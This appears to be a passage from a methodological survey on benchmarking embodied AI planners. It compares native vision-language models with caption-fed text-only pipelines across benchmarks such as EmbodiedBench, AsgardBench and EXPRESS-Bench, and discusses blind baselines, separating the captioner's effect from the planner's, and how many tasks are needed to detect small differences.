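Suppose a text-converted pipeline and a native VLM both succeed on about 57% of a benchmark's tasks. The captions may have kept everything the planner needed from the images. Or neither agent may have needed the images, in which case the result is no evidence about the captions. To find out which, a designer has to run the planner without images or captions.

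The text of a household task often contains much of the information needed to plan it. One instruction in Yang and colleagues' EmbodiedBench, "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator", names the object, the destination and the preparation. In EB-ALFRED, the part of the benchmark built on the ALFRED dataset, the prompt also lists every action the agent can take, between 171 and 298 depending on the scene. An entry such as "find a Cabinet_10" suggests that the kitchen has at least ten cabinets. The "find" action takes the robot to an object wherever it is, so the agent can write most of a plan before it sees the room, and error messages can help it correct the rest.

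### An error message in place of a closed door

This invented episode uses EB-ALFRED's actions and follows its rules. The instruction is "put the mug in the sink", and the mug is in the kitchen's only cabinet. The agent is blind, so it never receives what the last column describes.

| Step | Action | Reply from the environment | What the camera shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a mug | Success | A closed cabinet door |
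| 2 | Pick up the mug | Invalid: the cabinet is closed | The same closed door |
| 3 | Open the cabinet | Success | A mug on a shelf |
| 4 | Pick up the mug | Success | The mug in the gripper |
| 5 | Find a sink | Success | A sink |
| 6 | Put down the object in hand | Success, task complete | The mug in the sink |

A native VLM that recognised the closed door, or a text-only planner whose caption mentioned it, would skip step 2 and finish in five actions. But EB-ALFRED allows 30 steps and up to ten invalid actions per episode, so all three agents succeed and the success rate shows no difference.

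If the reply in step 2 were only "invalid", the blind agent would have to guess the reason. The prompt gives the rules for picking things up, so the agent could consider whether the robot was too far away, its gripper was full, or the mug was behind a closed door. With no reply at all, the agent might go on to the sink with an empty gripper.

Messages like these can substitute for images only where a wrong action breaks a rule. EB-ALFRED has no rule against picking up a dirty mug, so an agent that needed a clean one would get no warning.

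### EmbodiedBench's language-only runs

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all four parts of EmbodiedBench with and without images. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat are household tasks with high-level actions. In EB-Navigation, the agent walks to an object, moving 25 centimetres or turning 90 degrees at a time. In EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm by specifying the gripper's positions and angles.

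| Environment | Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, blind | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

On the household tasks, GPT-4o did about as well without images as with them, and GPT-4o-mini did better without them. On EB-ALFRED's basic tasks, GPT-4o scored 64% with images and 62% without. Other parts of the prompt mattered more than the images. When Yang and colleagues removed the ten worked examples, GPT-4o's success on these tasks fell to around 40%. In a sample of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED, they attributed only 4% of the errors to perception.

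Even the tasks that identify objects by their appearance didn't need images. Without images, GPT-4o's score on these tasks rose from 46% to 52% in EB-ALFRED and from 68% to 74% in EB-Habitat. The text in the prompts may be enough to identify the objects. One EB-Habitat instruction asks for "a small red object with green top" to be moved to a large grey piece of furniture with a backrest. The list of actions includes a strawberry and a sofa, so the model can infer which objects are meant. Another task may mention the black table, and a worked example in the prompt identifies table 1 as the black one.

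On EB-Habitat's long tasks, which involve several objects, GPT-4o's score fell from 64% to 36% without images, a large loss that does not show in the averages. The robot can navigate only to furniture and fixtures, so the agent has to search for the objects. Seeing what is on each surface probably saves many steps.

Navigation was much harder without images. GPT-4o's overall score fell by 40 points, and its score on tasks where the target starts out of view fell from 55% to zero. Navigation has no "find" action to locate the target, and collision messages may name the obstacle but don't give the target's direction.

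Even without images, the prompt for the manipulation tasks lists the coordinates of every numbered object, such as "object 3" at [50, 42, 17], but not its shape or colour. An agent told to pick up the star knows where all the objects are but has to guess which one is the star. With only a handful of objects on the table, such guesses probably explain much of GPT-4o's 16.2%. GPT-4o-mini's small gain without images amounts to four tasks.

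Yang and colleagues conclude that low-level tasks depend on vision far more than high-level ones, and advise designers to pay more attention to low-level tasks. Their result is clear for their own tasks, but SCOPER's actions are also high-level, and its models rarely succeeded with black images. The level of the actions therefore can't fully explain how much a task depends on vision.

### AsgardBench

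Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) designed *AsgardBench* to have high-level tasks that an agent can't solve without looking. It has 108 task instances of 12 types and uses the same simulator as EB-ALFRED. A "find" action again removes the need to search, but here one instruction can require different plans depending on what the agent sees.

For example, an agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, and empty or full. The sink may contain a potato or a bottle, which the agent has to remove before the tap will work. At every turn, the model writes a plan for the whole remaining task, but the benchmark carries out only the first action. The model then gets images from before and after that action, its earlier plan, and a list of past actions marked "Success" or "Failure".

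Tupini and colleagues varied this feedback. One version removed the marks, and another added reasons, such as "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean". They ran six of the nine models with all three kinds of feedback, with and without images. The table gives success rates in per cent. These are medians over several runs, except for GPT-5.2, which had one run. Each task accounts for about 0.9 percentage points.

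| Model | Images, simple marks | Blind, simple marks | Images, reasons | Blind, reasons | Images, no feedback | Blind, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 35.2 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | 25.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 66.4 | 41.4 | 55.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 13.9 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
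| GLM-4.6V | 30.6 | 8.3 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 23.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 4.2 | 41.2 | 8.6 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

Images with simple marks more than doubled the score of every model except the two weakest, which did slightly worse with images than without. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 completed over a third of the tasks without images. A model that knows the rules can learn a good deal from the word "Failure" alone. In a worked example from the prompt, the agent fails to drink from a mug and infers that the mug is empty. Food can't go on a dirty plate, so an agent can also test whether a plate is clean by trying to put food on it.

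Adding reasons to the failure marks made images seem less important for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-K2.5 but more important for GPT-4o. Without images, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 13.9% to 38.3%, which is higher than either of its scores with images and feedback. A benchmark that always gave reasons would therefore make images look useless to this model. For Kimi-K2.5, the advantage of having images shrank from 47 points to 25. For GPT-4o, it grew from 19 points to 33, because the reasons helped much more when the model could also see the scene.

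Tupini and colleagues attribute the strong results of text-only agents in EmbodiedBench and ALFWorld to detailed failure messages. GPT-4o's scores suggest that the messages are only part of the cause. In EB-ALFRED, which also gives reasons for failures, GPT-4o did as well without images as with them. In AsgardBench, when the messages gave reasons for failures, it scored 8.6% without images and 41.2% with them. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and step limits, but much of the contrast probably comes from AsgardBench's use of tasks whose correct plan depends on the scene.

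The size of the gap also depends on how readable the images are. AsgardBench draws a translucent hand over anything the agent is holding, because a held saltshaker otherwise looks as if it is standing on the table. Without the hand, GLM-4.6V's score with images fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. The benchmark also moves slices of food apart so they look sliced, and leaves out the pepper shaker because it looks like the saltshaker. These edits would also help a captioner, so captions of these frames may be better than captions of unedited ones.

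### When the text already contains the map

Images can also be redundant because the prompt describes the whole scene. *Assessing the Value of Visual Input* (Colan, Davila and Hasegawa, 2025) tested 15 models on finding a path through a grid. The text gave the grid size, the start, the goal and the coordinates of every obstacle. A second version added a picture of the same grid. The model had to write the complete path in one reply, without entering an obstacle or visiting any cell twice.

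These are the average success rates on 8×8 grids, where each model attempted 20 problems:

| Models | Text | Text with a worked example | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small | 23% | 24% | 18% |
| 4 medium | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| 8 large | 34% | 28% | 33% |

Adding an image to the text made no consistent difference to success rates. For the small models, the five-point difference between text alone and text with an image was three attempts out of 60. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the image, because the prompt with the image also told the model to check it against the list of obstacles before planning. Success rates fell sharply on larger grids.

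The text already specified every obstacle, so the picture added no information for a model that could use the list. The low scores therefore suggest that the models had trouble planning a path from known facts. Colan and colleagues did not test the models with the image alone, so the scores don't show how well the models read a grid from a picture.

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did compare the two forms separately, presenting four puzzles, including a two-dimensional maze, either as images or as patterns of text characters. GPT-5 did better with text on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. Every model did better with images on a puzzle about matchstick equations, probably because the text version distorted the digits. Equal scores in the path-planning study therefore don't rule out large differences in how well a model reads each form.

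### Removing images, blacking them out and withholding feedback

A designer can make a native VLM blind by leaving the images out of its prompt. The result may depend on whether the designer also tells the model that the images are missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models with questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on six standard image and video question-answering benchmarks without the visual input.

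When the prompt instead told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model makes more use of hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it has an image. They haven't established the mechanism, but two blind scores can differ because of one sentence in the prompt.

Embodied benchmarks can have the same problem. EmbodiedBench's standard prompt asks the model to describe what it sees before planning. If a designer removed the image but kept this instruction, a model might invent a mug on the counter and plan around it. In a closed loop, this could hurt the model's performance because the kitchen may have no mug there. In a multiple-choice test, however, an invented picture can still lead to the right option.

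SCOPER uses black images, which remove the scene but keep the prompt and the number of images the same. A model could still interpret a black image as a dark room or a camera pressed against a wall, and waste steps turning around. For a text-only planner, the nearest equivalent is to replace every caption with a fixed sentence, such as "no description available".

A different kind of control keeps the agent's images but withholds the environment's feedback, to measure how much a model relies on that feedback to learn what its actions did. Wang and colleagues tried this with four models on four tasks, including two mazes in which the feedback normally reports when the agent hits a wall. Every model's average score fell. In AsgardBench, Kimi-K2.5 lost nearly 14 points when it had images but no feedback.

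Researchers disagree about whether an agent should get such messages. *World-aware Planning Narratives Enhance Large Vision-Language Model Planner* (2025) treats feedback from the environment as privileged information and works from images without it. Yang and colleagues justify using this feedback in their navigation tasks by arguing that a real robot could obtain it. That argument is reasonable for a collision, which a bump sensor can detect, but less convincing for "the cabinet is closed", since a robot would need to perceive the door to produce that message.

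Removing both images and feedback gives the strictest test of what a model can do from the instruction and general knowledge alone. Under these conditions, GPT-4o completed none of AsgardBench's tasks, while Kimi-K2.5 completed about one in seven. In the version Xu and colleagues describe, the whole LoTa-WAH benchmark resembles a blind run because the model receives no new observations after the opening list. A high score there is evidence that a model can plan by trial and error, but hardly any evidence that it can plan from descriptions of a scene.

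### Counting from the blind score

The contribution of a caption is the difference it makes to the same planner with the same feedback:

S(caption, p) − S(none, p).

Suppose a captioning pipeline with GPT-4o as its planner scored 57% on both EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation. On EB-ALFRED, that is one point below what GPT-4o scores without images, so the captions would have added nothing measurable. On EB-Navigation, it is 40 points above what GPT-4o scores without images, and the captions would have replaced the images almost perfectly.

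The blind score has to come from the same planner that the pipeline uses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36% blind on AsgardBench with simple marks, so a pipeline score of 36% would be no improvement for it but a gain of 32 points for GPT-4o. Strong planners guess better, so using one blind score for all planners would attribute some of the strong planners' correct guesses to the captions.

The share of the image advantage that captions keep, as in the earlier SCOPER table, is meaningful only if images clearly help. GPT-4o's image advantage on EB-ALFRED is slightly negative, so dividing by it would give a meaningless figure. Separate results for each kind of task are also useful, because EB-Habitat's average doesn't show the 28 points that GPT-4o lost on long tasks.

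A blind score is a baseline for measuring what descriptions add, but a pipeline can score below it. A false or distracting description can make the planner perform worse than it would with no description, as may have happened with some of the scene-graph text in OpenEQA.

Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between scores with and without images, and deleting every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without the image. This filtering removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models in two of them.

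Deletion can remove multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly only by guessing. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the procedure would delete nearly half of a test even if every question required the image. Deletion works better for household tasks, because a blind agent rarely completes a long sequence of correct actions by luck. But it could still remove most of a benchmark like EB-ALFRED, where GPT-4o alone solved 58% of the tasks without images.

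## Separating the captioner's effect from the planner's

A blind run measures how much captions help one planner, but it doesn't show why a native VLM scores higher or lower than a text-converted pipeline. One extra run separates the part of that gap due to the change of input from the part due to the change of planner.

### The run in the middle

Let v be a native VLM, t a text-only planner and c a captioner. Adding and subtracting v's score with captions gives

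S(images, v) − S(c, t) = [S(images, v) − S(c, v)] + [S(c, v) − S(c, t)].

The first bracket is the conversion loss, which is how much v's score drops when captions replace its images. The second is the planner difference, which is how much higher v scores than t when both use the same captioner. Calculating either one requires S(c, v), so the VLM has to repeat the tasks using the captions.

In an ordinary two-factor experiment, the intermediate condition could also be t with images, but here t can't read images. The loss from converting images to text therefore describes only v, and it doesn't estimate how much t would gain if its developer added vision.

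Wei and colleagues ran this middle condition in SCOPER. Of the 31.9-point gap between GPT-6 Astra with images and Qwen3.8-27B with captions, 28.0 points come from converting images to captions and 3.9 from the difference between planners. In *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test on first-person videos, GPT-5.2 both writes the captions and answers from them. This provides the middle condition for GPT-5.2, provided the same model also answers from the videos.

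The captioner and the planner can each have a large effect even when the total gap is small. The clearest example is from geometry rather than embodied planning. *CapGeo-Bench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested every pairing of four captioners and eight solver models on MathVerse, a set of geometry questions with figures. In the vision-only version, the question is printed in the picture. In the vision-intensive version, the question is in text but the figure holds much of the information. The table splits the gap between Gemini-2.5-pro with images and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, with captions.

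| Version and captioner | Gemini, images | Gemini, captions | DeepSeek-R1, captions | Total gap | Conversion cost | Planner difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only, GPT-o3 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 68.2 | −1.8 | 6.1 | −7.9 |
| Vision-only, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.4 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| Vision-intensive, GPT-o3 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 7.7 | −3.4 | 11.1 |
| Vision-intensive, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6 | 75.1 | 70.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

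In the first row, Gemini lost 6.1 points by switching from images to captions. DeepSeek-R1 still finished slightly ahead because it used the same captions better, so its lead doesn't show that the captions preserved everything. In the third row, Gemini led by 7.7 points, but it did even better with captions than with images, so conversion can't explain its lead. The last two rows have similar total gaps, but the split between captioner and planner is quite different.

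A run with both the caption and the image cannot replace the middle run, because its score is a poor guide to performance with either input alone. On the vision-intensive problems, GPT-o3 scored 73.0% with images, 75.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, and only 46.6% with both. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to conflicts between a poor caption and the image.

In a closed loop, the performance difference between planners reflects more than how well they read captions, because a planner that opens the right cupboard gets more useful captions afterwards.

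### EXPRESS-Bench

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, ran a small crossed design in an embodied setting. Their benchmark, EXPRESS-Bench, has 2,044 questions, such as where someone left a bathrobe, about 3D scans of real buildings. In this comparison, the captioner worked from a recorded walk to the right place instead of an agent's own exploration. It saw the question and described frames drawn at random from the walk, about one for every ten steps. A language model then answered from the descriptions.

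A vision-language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Jiang and colleagues divided the grade by 5 to get a percentage, so a completely wrong answer scores 20%. Rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 100%, as OpenEQA does, would multiply every difference below by 1.25.

| Language model | Blind | LLaVA-1.5 captions | GPT-4o-mini captions | Gain from changing captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.15 | 60.63 | 62.60 | 1.97 |
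| GPT-4 | 58.96 | 59.53 | 62.56 | 3.03 |
| LLaMA-3-8b | 57.25 | 58.59 | 59.95 | 1.36 |

Replacing LLaVA's captions with GPT-4o-mini's raised the score by 2.1 points on average. Averaged over the two captioners, DeepSeek-V3 beat LLaMA-3-8b by 2.3 points. Both figures depend on which models were tested, so they don't show that the captioner and the language model matter about equally in general. A better captioner than GPT-4o-mini might have raised the scores much more.

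Frame sampling also limited how much any captioner could help. The questions concern the last frame of each walk, and a random sample of about one frame in ten usually misses it, though a neighbouring frame may show a similar view. This may be why even the better captions added only 2.7 to 3.6 points to the blind scores, while people scored 83.99.

GPT-4o-mini's captions may also have had an unfair advantage over LLaVA's because GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, which people then filtered. If it described a brown chair as red in a reference answer, it might make the same mistake in a caption, and the grader would reward the match. The table doesn't show how much of the 2.1 points came from such agreement.

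### Why captions scored higher than frames

GPT-4o-mini also answered the questions directly from randomly drawn frames and scored 58.37. All three language models exceeded that score when given GPT-4o-mini's captions, and DeepSeek-V3 slightly exceeded it with no observations. Jiang and colleagues conclude that extracting the critical information matters more than supplying many images.

That could be right, but the run that would test it is missing. If x is the score GPT-4o-mini would get from its own captions, the gap between it and DeepSeek-V3 is

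58.37 − 62.60 = (58.37 − x) + (x − 62.60) = −4.23.

The published scores are consistent with GPT-4o-mini scoring either 62 or 58 with captions (x). If x is 62, captions would have raised its score by 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3 would be only 0.6 points better at using them. If x is 58, captions would have lowered its score by 0.4 points, and DeepSeek-V3 would be 4.6 points better at using them.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 may have beaten GPT-4o-mini's image score because they are better at answering questions. Their blind scores make this plausible, but it doesn't explain why LLaMA-3-8b, a small open model, also beat that score by 1.6 points when it had the captions. Comparing GPT-4o-mini's image score with its own blind score would show whether the frames improved its answers at all.

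Another possibility is that the pipeline did more work on each question. As captioner, GPT-4o-mini received the question and one frame at a time, so it could write "the bathrobe is on the hook" and leave the language model little to do. As answerer, it had to process all the frames at once. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation, but in this one the gain would come from processing each frame separately with the question, not from turning images into text. Letting GPT-4o-mini answer from each frame separately, then choose among its answers, would test this.

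Another of their results suggests that images weren't the problem. In their exploring agent, GPT-4o-mini answered from the view at which it had decided to stop, and scored 63.95, higher than every captioning pipeline and 5.6 points above its own score with random frames. The same model could evidently answer well from a well-chosen image. This supports the claim that selecting information matters, but it isn't a reason to prefer captions.

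Lucky guesses may also raise the scores, because the answering prompt told models to guess when they lacked information. For the exploring agents, Jiang and colleagues calculated a stricter score, which multiplies each grade by 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the answer fits what the agent finally saw. This lowered the score of 63.95 to 40.55. The captioning pipelines have no stricter score, so some of their lead over GPT-4o-mini could come from better guessing.

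### VisEscape

*VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared images and captions in a closed loop. The agent must escape from 20 virtual rooms by searching them and opening locks, with three attempts per room. In a second set of runs, the environment gives a hint whenever the agent has made no progress for 30 steps, and some hints contain the code for a lock.

| Planner | Input | Escapes without hints | Escapes with hints |
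|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Images | 13.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | Captions | 10.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Images | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Captions | 11.7% | 53.3% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | Images | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | InternVL's captions | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | InternVL's captions | 10.3% | 80.0% |

The first four rows include the middle run because the same model worked from both inputs. The differences are two to four attempts out of 60, too few to tell whether conversion helped or hurt.

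With hints, InternVL's captions appear to hurt performance when Qwen2.5-32B is the planner and to help when the DeepSeek model is. Both planners have the same architecture, but the DeepSeek model had further training in reasoning. Switching to it added 45 points. A paper that tested only one of the two would have attributed the planner's effect to the captions.

Lim and colleagues never ran InternVL on its own captions, so the exact split between the captioner's effect and the planner's is unknown. They chose Qwen2.5-32B because it is the language model InternVL was built on, which makes it a reasonable stand-in. But InternVL's further training may have changed how it reads text as well as images. Even in the image runs, the agent's long-term memory stored captions of what it had seen, so the comparison understates the change from an agent that uses only images to one that uses only text.

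### Interaction and changes of rank

Captioner and planner interact when the difference between two planners depends on the captioner. For planners p₁ and p₂ and captioners c₁ and c₂, the size of the interaction is

[S(c₁, p₁) − S(c₁, p₂)] − [S(c₂, p₁) − S(c₂, p₂)].

The interaction between captioner and planner is the change in the score gap between two planners when the captioner changes. If it is zero, a better captioner raises both planners' scores equally, and a designer can compare the planners with either captioner. In EXPRESS-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4 by 1.10 points with LLaVA's captions and by 0.04 with GPT-4o-mini's, an interaction of 1.06. The order of the three language models was the same with both captioners. Two planners change order only when the difference between their scores is positive with one captioner and negative with the other.

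In CapGeo-Bench, which of two text-only models scored higher depended on the captioner. On the vision-intensive problems, DeepSeek-R1 beat Qwen2.5-72B by 5.6 to 8.3 points with three of the captioners, but finished 1.3 points behind with GPT-o3's captions. No captioner was best for both models, since DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-72B scored highest with captions from GPT-o3.

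*SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026), which is unrelated to SCOPER, has the largest crossed design among these embodied tests. The agent has to complete 536 tasks, such as counting cars or reading a shop sign, by turning and zooming a camera. The planner receives no images and instead sends questions to a vision model, which replies in text. *SCOPE* combines six planners with three vision models and tests one further pair. These are the scores for four of the planners, averaged over eight kinds of task.

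| Planner | Moondream2 | Moondream2, 4-bit | Moondream3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.7% | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, quantised | 69.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 70.6% | 66.8% | 69.3% |

Qwen3-Next-80B was the best planner with Moondream2, while the unquantised Qwen3-30B was best with Moondream3. The gap between these two planners changed by 7.8 points when the vision model changed. The gap between Qwen3-30B and its quantised copy, the same model stored at lower numerical precision, changed by almost as much. The copy led by 2.3 points with Moondream2 and trailed by 4.7 with Moondream3, a change of 7.0 points. Quantisation may have some real effect, but such a large reversal between near-identical models suggests that much of the 7.8 is noise as well.

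Changing the captioner can also shift scores on individual skills while barely changing the average. When Moondream3 replaced Moondream2 as the captioner for Qwen3-Next-80B, the score on reading text rose from 55.6% to 83.3% and the score on describing objects fell from 48.3% to 34.8%, but the overall score changed by only 1.3 points.

With the same vision model, the planners' scores differed by up to 12.4 points, whereas changing the vision model changed no planner's score by more than 6.9 points. Yet Hindsbo and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck once the planner is good enough. When they counted every failure an AI judge had blamed on the vision model as a success, the average rose from 66.2% to 82.0%. Both findings can hold because the three vision models come from one family and may fail on many of the same images, so switching between them reveals little about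 how much a far better one would help. However, 82.0% is probably too high an estimate for a perfect vision model, because a planner can still fail after a correct reply.

The planner writes the questions in this system, so the vision model's effect depends on the planner. A planner that asks about "the car on the right" gets a more useful reply than one that asks about "the car". Some interaction between the two is likely in any pipeline of this kind. To exclude it, a designer would have to give every planner the same prewritten captions.

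How captions reach the planner can also matter. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) gave several models the same captions, either all at once or through a search tool. The choice made a significant difference for Gemini but not for Claude. This doesn't prove that the effect differs between the two models, which would require comparing the two effects directly with a statistical test.

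Which method works better can also depend on the type of task. In *ViPlan* (2025), the same vision-language models either planned directly or checked facts in the images for a conventional planning program. Checking facts worked better for stacking blocks, while direct planning worked better for household tasks.

### How many tasks a two-point effect needs

The EXPRESS-Bench table gives no confidence intervals, so it doesn't show which small differences would hold on a new set of questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing such scores, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items. In one public comparison it reanalysed, a third of the gaps between adjacent entries in the ranking were not statistically significant.

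It is best to run both captioners on the same tasks and analyse the difference in scores task by task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two models. A hard task lowers both scores, so the effect of its difficulty mostly cancels out in the difference.

Suppose one planner attempts n tasks with each of two captioners. Let d be the true difference in success rate, and q the share of tasks on which one run succeeds and the other fails. To detect the difference in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a designer needs about

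n = 7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

tasks, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. As an illustration, take a two-point effect (d = 0.02) and assume that the outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks (q = 0.2). The answer is about 3,900 tasks. If each captioner had its own separate set of tasks, with success rates near 50%, it would be about 9,800 per captioner.

Embodied benchmarks are much smaller than that. Under the same assumption, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 7 points on EB-ALFRED's 300 tasks and about 12 points on AsgardBench's 108.

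Interactions are even harder to detect because they combine four scores. If the noise in the two differences is independent, detecting a two-point interaction takes twice as many tasks, about 7,800, and detecting a one-point interaction takes about 31,000.

The same reasoning gives a rough margin of error for EXPRESS-Bench, whose grades are not simply right or wrong. If we assume, again for illustration, that the difference between two agents on a single question has a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin for 2,044 questions is about ±1.3 points, or ±1.8 for an interaction. The average captioner effect of 2.1 points would probably be real, but the data would not establish DeepSeek-V3's 1.10-point lead over GPT-4, the interaction of 1.06 points, or DeepSeek-V3's small blind lead over GPT-4o-mini with frames.

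Even these margins may be too narrow, because the 2,044 questions are not independent. They come from only 777 walks, and several questions can concern the same final view. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Captions add a source of noise of their own. A captioner may mention a stain on one attempt and omit it on the next, so a single set of captions partly measures luck. If τ² is the variance in how much different tasks favour one captioner, and ω² the variance between repeated runs of the same task, the variance of the average difference over n tasks with m runs each is

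(τ² + ω²/m) / n.

Repeating each task reduces only the second term. If the 0.2 in the earlier example is split equally between the two terms, running each task three times lowers the number of tasks needed from 3,900 to about 2,600. But it raises the number of runs per captioner from 3,900 to 7,800, so it is better to add new tasks if they are available. With 300 tasks, differences below about 5 points would be hard to detect even with unlimited repetition, unless the designer cares only about those particular tasks.

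Running 300 tasks with five sets of captions gives 1,500 runs, but runs of the same task aren't independent, so the analysis has to group them by task. In a closed loop, regenerating the captions for a task also means rerunning the whole episode.

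## How benchmarks arrange the comparison

Benchmarks handle text-only planners in five ways. Some leave them out, some give them a separate track, and some list them as a labelled group of baselines. Others offer the same tasks in several observation modes, and still others rank pipelines and native VLMs together. The choice affects which scores a reader can fairly compare.

### Leaving text-only planners out

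The simplest option is to test only models that accept images. Yang and colleagues ranked 19 such models in EmbodiedBench. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tests 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families on 1,085 task samples. At each turn, every model receives one image from the agent's camera and replies with one action. A ranking like this compares models on the same kind of input but doesn't measure text-only planners.

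Some benchmarks have a good reason to exclude text-only planners. In SCOPER, Wei and colleagues withhold all text about whether an action worked, because judging this from images is one of the abilities they want to test. Such a planner would have to leave part of that judgment to a captioner.

A benchmark that admits only native VLMs may still include tasks that don't need images. GPT-4o completed 58% of EmbodiedBench's ALFRED-based tasks with no image input, so a strong text-only model might have done well on them without captions.

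### PCA-Bench and its separate track

*PCA-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has a separate track for text-only planners. It tests single decisions, with no closed loop. The model gets an image, a question and a short list of possible actions, and chooses an action. The images are photographs of roads, views of ALFRED's simulated homes, and scenes from Minecraft. In one question, the photograph shows a road in heavy snow, and the right action is to slow down.

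In the main track, native VLMs receive the images. A second track covers VLMs with extra training on examples made for the benchmark. The third, called "modality conversion", is for language models without image input. In this track, the planner calls tools from a list and reads their outputs until it chooses an action.

For road photographs, the tools are a traffic-sign detector, a counter of cars, pedestrians and bicycles, a text reader, a weather classifier and a captioner. In the other two settings, the tools read the simulator's state. They list the objects in view and in the robot's hand in one setting, and the nearby creatures and the player's inventory in the other. The native VLMs also get the held items and the inventory as text, because these are hard to see in an image.

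Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 300 questions, 100 from each setting. The action score is the share of questions where the model picked the right action. The ChatGPT scores come from an earlier version of the work, *Towards End-to-End Embodied Decision Making via Multi-modal Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

| Model and input | Traffic | Home | Minecraft | Average |
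|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, images | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, tools | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT, tools | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

GPT-4V and GPT-4 with tools have similar averages, but GPT-4 with tools scored 0.04 higher in traffic, 0.11 lower in the home and 0.03 lower in Minecraft. The overall winner therefore depends on the mix of questions. If the home and Minecraft questions stayed equal in number, GPT-4 with tools would lead once traffic questions made up more than about 64% of the test.

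In the traffic tasks, the tools probably helped because the sign detector was built for that task, and Chen and colleagues report that it recognised signs better than GPT-4V. This advantage may not carry over to other photographs, because the detector's training data came from the same dataset as the benchmark's road images.

In the home, the tools gave GPT-4 the names of objects but not their positions or states. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to reasoning errors that build up over several steps, but missing details could also explain it. The benchmark's perception score doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model gets full marks for mentioning a single key concept, such as "plant". GPT-4 with tools scored higher than GPT-4V on perception in the home (0.85 versus 0.81) but chose the right action less often.

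One traffic question shows how a missing detail can change a decision. GPT-4V recognised that the street wasn't crowded and recommended driving on. The tools reported 14 cars to GPT-4 but not their positions, and it recommended slowing down. A detector normally has to locate cars in order to count them, so the positions were probably lost when the tool reduced its output to a number. Including the positions might have corrected this decision without a better detector or planner.

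Each setting has 100 questions, so the lead in traffic is four questions and could easily be chance. The 11-question loss in the home is stronger evidence, but it would be statistically significant only if one system was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 32 questions.

The planner mattered more than the choice between images and tools. ChatGPT had the same tools as GPT-4 but scored 0.20 lower on average. Vicuna, an open language model, couldn't call the tools well enough for Chen and colleagues to report a score. Their track therefore also tests tool use, which a planner wouldn't need if it received captions.

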